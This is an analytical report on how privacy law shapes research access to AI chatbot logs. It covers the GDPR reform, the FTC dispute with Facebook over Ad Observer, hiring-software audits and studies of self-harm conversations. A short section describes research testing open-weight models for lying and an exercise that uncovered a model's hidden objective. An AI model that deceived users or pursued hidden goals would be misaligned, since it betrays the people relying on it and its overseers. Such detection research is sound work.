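| Work inside the company | Whatever the company offers | The company influences which questions researchers ask |
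| Article 40 | Users of designated services in the EU | Most stand-alone chatbots are missing |

### When a company cites privacy

Facebook made the clearest claim that a privacy rule forced it to stop research. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University had built Ad Observer, a browser extension that thousands of volunteers used to send the researchers copies of the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to take part, and that disabling the accounts was in line with its privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

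Two days later Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate, because the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then conceded that the order had not required it to disable the accounts. It had relied on its own judgement about privacy, in a dispute over research that could embarrass it. According to the researchers, the people whose data worried Facebook were mainly advertisers, whose names already appear on the advertisements.

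The regulator could settle the legal question in two days because it had written the order. Hospitals that refused lawful requests after 2003 rarely had their reading of HIPAA tested so quickly, and the same is true of AI companies' reading of privacy rules today.

In 2025, OpenAI and publishers suing it for copyright infringement, including the New York Times, fought in court over access to ChatGPT's logs. The publishers wanted a sample of conversations to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million but later objected to handing over all of it, arguing publicly that almost all the chats had nothing to do with the case and that sharing them would invade users' privacy. In November a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Both judges thought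 that removing those details and restricting access to the logs protected users well enough.

The publishers wanted evidence for a lawsuit, so the decision gives researchers no right of access. It does show how a court weighed an AI company's privacy objection, and that the safeguards mattered more than the number of chats. OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping the logs from its opponents, but its objection may still have been sincere, since its users had never expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations.

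A company's other conduct gives some evidence of how much weight to put on such an objection. A company that trains on the same chats and lets contractors read them has already accepted some risk to its users' privacy. Sharing the chats with an outsider adds the risk that the outsider will mishandle them, so refusing to send them can be consistent with training on them. Training on them is harder to reconcile with refusing an arrangement that puts users at almost no extra risk, such as running a researcher's program on the company's computers and releasing only the totals.

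#### The case for refusing

Chats are unusually private. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email. Even so, 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances.

Removing names from chatbot conversations does not make them anonymous. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each name with a number. Reporters soon identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. A conversation about a divorce or a rare illness contains far more detail than a search, and often describes relatives and colleagues who never used the chatbot.

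Chats also leak. In 2024 the chatbot supplier WotNot left more than 340,000 private logs open to anyone, according to Tran and colleagues. In 2025 researchers discovered that Google was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by mistake, some containing passport numbers and medical records. Neither leak came from research, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC, began with an app that a Cambridge University academic presented to users as research.

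Users do not seem to make an exception for researchers. Tran's team showed each of 300 participants 30 short descriptions of someone receiving their chats, randomly varying the recipient, purpose and safeguards. Consent, anonymization and the removal of personal details each made the sharing more acceptable. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a university or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was advertising or studying the risks of AI to society. The study measured opinions about imaginary cases and could have missed a small difference. Its results do not support a researcher's expectation that people will approve of access because the cause is good, or a company's assumption that its users are happier for its own staff to have access.

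### Where the EU's proposed changes stand

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The proposal is not yet law, and talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this is expected in February. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026).

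#### What counts as research

The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research but has no binding definition of it. The Commission proposed a broad one that covers technological development and allows a commercial aim. The member states' stricter draft of June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would require research to be autonomous and independent, follow the methods and ethics of its field, and produce "verifiable and transparent results". Companies could still qualify, and the draft allows some secrecy to protect trade secrets, but a safety team that studies users' chats and never publishes might not qualify.

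The two members of the Parliament in charge of the file disagree about how to define scientific research. Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026) reports that Aura Salla wants a definition modelled on the OECD's for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would limit it to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments would confirm that training and testing AI can be research, and others would exclude the development and training of AI altogether. That exclusion could cause problems for safety work if it applied to a team that trains a model to detect suicidal users. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, welcomes the Council's progress in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* (2026), but wants the definition to depend on method, not expected uses, and to include studies that repeat earlier ones.

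#### Using chats for AI without consent

The member states changed direction on AI. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, their April 2026 draft rejected a new article that would have let companies train AI on personal data without consent, as a "legitimate interest". The privacy group noyb reports that the October text contains such an article. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the result "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful.

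That reading comes from a group that campaigns against the change. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) describes the same provisions as clarifying the legal ground and the need for safeguards. Rudl calls the legal basis shaky and notes that people would keep a right to object. Under the June draft, a company would still have had to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, but could have cited in its favour that the work removed bias or made a system's outputs safer. Under that version, a safety team would have a reasonable argument for studying chats without asking each user.

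The argument would be weaker for the chats that matter most, those containing sensitive data. The June draft would let companies hold sensitive data that ended up in an AI system's data by accident, provided they had tried to keep it out and removed what they found. It did not cover sensitive data that a user types into a chatbot, or sensitive data that a project needs. A study of suicidal users needs such data, so it would still require explicit consent or a law that permits the research.

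#### Access requests and coded data

Another change could affect people who ask for their chats in order to donate them. The Commission wanted companies to be able to refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might argue that this covers a request made to help a researcher. The June draft would protect donors much better, because it required the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, with examples such as offering to withdraw the request in return for payment.

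White reports that the member states also kept the existing definition of personal data and added rules on coded (pseudonymised) data. The June draft asked Europe's data protection authorities to explain when coded data stop being personal for someone who cannot trace the people behind them. An outsider holding such data would then have far fewer duties under the GDPR. This would help more with tables of ages and dates than with conversations, because users often give their own names when they chat.

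These changes would mostly affect what a company or researcher may do with chats they already have. A company could still refuse to share its logs, unless Article 40 applied to it.

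## How to predict what a privacy rule will do to a given AI study

HIPAA's effect on a study depended on whether the study needed identifiable records, who could release them, and how the researchers asked. You can use the same facts to predict what a privacy rule will do to an AI study. The prediction has to compare the study with and without the rule, because the rule does no harm to a study that a company would have refused anyway.

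### Six questions, in order

1. Does the study need data about real people? If invented prompts or invented applicants would answer the question as well, the rule's effect is close to zero and the other questions hardly matter.
2. Which lawful route is open to this particular researcher? A company can often use data that an outsider cannot.
3. Who decides whether to release the data, and who pays if something goes wrong? If one organisation does both and gains nothing from the study, expect it to refuse some lawful requests.
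4. What consent rate is likely? The best guide is an earlier study that asked in the same way for something equally private.
5. Would the people who do not consent differ on the outcome? The error is the share who do not consent, multiplied by the difference between them and those who do.
6. What else blocks the study? Imagine the rule repealed, and ask whether the study would then go ahead.

The answer to the last question can change the whole forecast. As an invented example, suppose a company would agree to one in twenty requests from outsiders, and privacy law would then stop half of the studies it had agreed to. Of 1,000 proposed studies, 25 would go ahead. Repealing the law would raise that to 50, while requiring the company to share, with the law still in place, would raise it to 500. A researcher who has just had an approved study blocked by a privacy lawyer could easily overlook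 the 950 that the company refused.

### A test for deception in a public model

If anyone can download a model's weights, a researcher can run the model on their own computers, give it invented prompts and read its hidden layers without asking anyone for consent or a company for access. Goyal and colleagues ran their lie-detection tests on four such models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba.

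There is about a 95 percent chance that privacy law will stop or noticeably delay fewer than 1 percent of these tests. This forecast would be wrong if one in twenty of these researchers said in a survey that they had lost such a test to a privacy objection. A lack of computing power is a more likely obstacle, and so is the poor performance of current lie detectors on kinds of lies they were not trained on.

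Personal data can still enter a study in two ways. Testing whether the model deceives ordinary users requires real conversations or volunteers, and other researchers may want the training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Companies that publish a model's weights often withhold the training data, which may include personal information, but they also have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

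### An audit of hiring software in the EU

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a large employer's software rejects qualified applicants from ethnic minorities more often than other qualified applicants. To test this, the team needs to know applicants' ethnicity. Article 4a lets the employer and the software's supplier use such data to look for bias, but the team would normally need each applicant's consent. The employer decides whether to cooperate, and it would face any discrimination claims that followed.

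Real audits have had to work with incomplete data. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) studied about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The records gave candidates' country of origin but not their ethnicity, and 14.5 percent lacked the country too. Spanish candidates reached the shortlist 10.3 percent of the time, and candidates from outside the EU 6.5 percent. Galdón-Clavell calls this result only indicative, partly because the non-EU group was small. Complete data on origin would not have explained the gap, because the records contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience and the software supplier kept its matching method secret.

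Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, had much better access. The vendor pymetrics gave them 4.2 million applications to 156 employers and agreed that it could not veto their findings. Even so, about 60 percent of applicants had no race on record, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. When the researchers pooled all the jobs, the software recommended every racial group at least four-fifths as often as the most favoured one, which is the usual American threshold for adverse impact. The harm appeared only when they analysed each job separately, which took more data. In 10.6 percent of the jobs they could test, the software fell short of the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. They could run that test on only 772 of the 1,746 jobs, because too few applicants to the others had stated their race.

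Appealing to the public brings in fewer people. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) describes a campaign that asked workers across Europe to donate anonymous CVs and details such as their religion and origin. In a year it collected 1,139 usable donations, 78 percent of them in Spanish. Ethnic minorities were overrepresented, which fits the finding by He and colleagues that non-white job seekers were often more willing to share data. But Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist donors each made up less than 1 percent, or at most 11 people. The researchers modelled 1,730 synthetic CVs on the donations, and synthetic data cannot reliably describe groups that barely appear in the original.

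For a rough size, take the earlier employer with 109,000 applications, of which 1,090 come from qualified members of the smaller group. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants in the larger group. The smallest gap that the audit would have an 80 percent chance of detecting depends on how many people state their ethnicity:

| Share who state their ethnicity | Qualified minority applicants in the audit | Smallest gap the audit would probably detect |
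|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,090 | 4 points |
| 40%, as in the pymetrics data | 436 | 6 points |
| 21%, as among the Australian mothers | 229 | 9 points |

Asking for consent would therefore hide gaps of roughly 4 to 9 points, and unequal consent could distort larger ones.

The missing data may do less harm when an auditor is choosing a remedy. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), Tomar hid some people's race and sex from the methods that adjust a model to make it fairer. The audit's recommended method changed in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 54 percent when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels and a different random seed. However, Tomar used everyone's labels to measure the results, and a real auditor would not have them. Synthetic data do not solve that problem, since *Access Denied* (2025) finds that they can hide disparities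 between groups. That finding should help a company show, as Article 4a requires, that other data would not be adequate.

There is about a 90 percent chance that by December 2027, when testing becomes compulsory for high-risk systems, fewer than one in twenty large EU employers that use such software will have published its error rates by ethnicity. The main reason to expect this is that in New York, only 18 of 391 employers posted an audit.

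The second is that most of the missing audits would not be done even without the GDPR's restrictions, because of cost, secrecy and fear of claims. Confidence in this is only about 65 percent. A sharp rise in audits by ethnicity after July 2026, while audits by sex stayed flat, would prove it wrong.

### An outside study of self-harm conversations

To study what a stand-alone chatbot tells users who talk about harming themselves, researchers need real conversations, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. The EU's data-access law does not yet cover these chatbots, so an outside team has to persuade the company to share them or ask users for copies. If the company shared them, it would bear the consequences of a leak, and the findings might be used against it in court.

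*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gives an idea of how many users a paid appeal can bring in. It collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people, paying each $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be fewer than one of the 300. Donors needed at least 90 days of activity, and even if different people showed these signs in each of those 13 weeks, the total would be about six.

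A team that wanted 200 such people would therefore need between about 10,000 and 133,000 donors. He and colleagues cite a study in which 6.1 percent of people shared data from health apps, compared with 24 percent for Twitter. At 6.1 percent, the team would have to ask between about 170,000 and 2.2 million users.

People who agreed would probably differ from those who did not. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, who donated their chats with users who did not. People with higher well-being and the most intensive users were less likely to donate, so a donated sample might contain too many unhappy people and too few of the heaviest users. If users in danger were 1.5 times as likely to donate as everyone else, a true rate of 0.15 percent would appear as 0.22 percent in the sample. The users who came to most harm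 may be unable to donate at all.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers asked 767 people for the records of their paid survey work, and 425 shared them. People who shared their records and people who didn't used ChatGPT about equally, with medians of 0.25 and 0.26 conversations a day. But the researchers already had the ChatGPT histories of all 767, so the people least willing to share had dropped out earlier. They also compared how much people used ChatGPT, not how distressed they were.

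Until the end of 2027, outside studies of self-harm on stand-alone chatbots will probably rely on data from at most a few thousand donors, or on analyses that the company's own staff run (about 85 percent confidence). This prediction would be wrong if vetted researchers got access to the full logs. Privacy law will shrink the donated samples, but repealing it would not give researchers access to the logs, because the company could still refuse (about 75 percent confidence).

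If the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI could no longer refuse researchers as it pleased, but privacy law would still apply. If regulators then rejected most requests because the researchers could not protect the data, privacy law would be a bigger obstacle than this forecast assumes.

### Where the comparison with HIPAA holds

Hospitals and AI companies both bear the risk of releasing data, while most of the benefit of a good study goes to other people. In both fields, small groups also disappear from the data first because they start with the fewest people, as Black applicants did in the pymetrics data.

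Unclear rules should also lead some companies to refuse requests that others grant, as happened among hospitals, although the evidence for AI companies is thinner. For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in 2024. The developers disagreed about which privacy risks were most urgent, and gave unclear regulation as one reason they felt unprepared. These findings aren't about requests from researchers, but companies whose staff disagree this much are unlikely to answer the same request in the same way.

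### Where it fails

An AI company may lose more from a study than it could from a privacy violation. In the earlier example, the hospital gained nothing from a study and expected to lose $500 from a possible violation and spend $1,000 handling the request. Suppose an AI company faces the same costs and also expects an unflattering study to cost it $200,000 in lawsuits and lost customers. Removing the privacy risk would save the company $500 but wouldn't change its decision. Clearer guidance might have persuaded a cautious hospital, but this company would share data only if the law required it to.

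A chatbot company can also study conversations that outsiders cannot see, whereas patients who did not consent at Michigan were missing from the registry for everyone. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems with several connected parts, found that nearly 75 percent of the audits used an internal approach. A rule that keeps outsiders from the data may therefore reduce what the public learns much more than it reduces research.

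Under HIPAA a review board can waive consent, but most AI companies have no independent board with that power. A university's review board can approve its researchers' plans to study chatbot logs, but it cannot authorise the company to release the logs. Outside researchers therefore have to ask users for consent, which brings low response rates, or rely on the company to share the logs voluntarily.

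Conversations are also harder to de-identify than hospital codes. The files that donors exported for *Bowling with ChatGPT* included a profile with their name, phone number and email address, which a program can easily delete. But the same details, and many less obvious ones, can appear anywhere in the messages. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers works best on records with a column for each identifier, so a company that wanted to share chats would have no comparable checklist.

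Someone who reasons from HIPAA alone will tend to overestimate how much privacy law causes companies to refuse outsiders, and to underestimate how much work it takes to protect people once a company agrees.

### What auditors name as obstacles

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI auditors or safety researchers to rank privacy law against access, cost and secrecy. The closest evidence comes from interviews, literature reviews and proposals. Of the four below, two put access first, and none names privacy law as the main obstacle:

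- *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists access to models, legal protection for auditors and institutional legitimacy. The legal danger it describes is that companies may threaten researchers who probe their models.
- Brundage and colleagues summarise four urgent challenges for audits of the leading AI companies: quality standards, too few auditors, weak incentives and technical readiness. None of their eight main recommendations is to change privacy law.
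- *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* identifies access to datasets and model parameters as the constraint. The GDPR appears there as a source of access rights that regulators enforce weakly.
- For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), interviewers asked people who build AI systems how they would prepare for an audit. Many could show some bias tests but would struggle to produce all the records that the GDPR and the AI Act require, partly for lack of time.

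Privacy law comes up much more in fairness research, where it restricts the data auditors need. Lack of access can tentatively be ranked as the largest obstacle to AI studies, with secrecy a main reason for refusing it, followed by cost and then privacy law. In fairness audits, privacy law may come second. This ranking is based on the obstacles that authors chose to discuss, and many of them want more access to companies, much as the epidemiologists who answered Ness's survey wanted a looser rule. It may also miss people who gave up studies of personal data. A better survey would ask researchers about the last three studies they planned and what stopped or changed each one.

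### A trial that could be run

No AI study seems to match the HIPAA trials, which randomly assigned people to receive the legal form or not. The nearest is *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), in which people in Switzerland tried a chatbot and then chose whether to donate their anonymised questions. The researchers compared several versions of the consent process, some with detailed controls over how the data would be used. The study had less than the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. Because it compared ways of asking for consent, it also cannot show how a legal requirement would affect a study.

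Researchers could get closer by offering volunteers a free chatbot for a month. Everyone would first complete a short questionnaire about their well-being, then be asked for permission to study their chats. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, would see one plain screen with a link to the full privacy notice. The other half would have to go through the whole notice before answering. If 20 percent consented after the plain screen and the full notice reduced that share by three in ten, as the HIPAA form did, the trial would need about 610 people in each group to detect the drop. The questionnaire would show whether unhappier people were more likely to refuse. But only about 120 people in the plain-screen group and 85 in the full-notice group would consent, so the trial could detect only a large difference in well-being between those who consented in each group.

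A second trial could test the companies by sending them all one protocol, as Newgard's team did with 27 hospitals. Researchers would ask 120 companies to run the same program on their own computers and return only totals. Half of the companies, chosen at random, would also get a letter from the data protection authority confirming that the request was lawful. If the letter raised the share that agreed from 10 to 30 percent, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. If the letter made no difference, secrecy or cost would be a more likely obstacle than privacy law, although some companies might not trust a letter to protect them in court.
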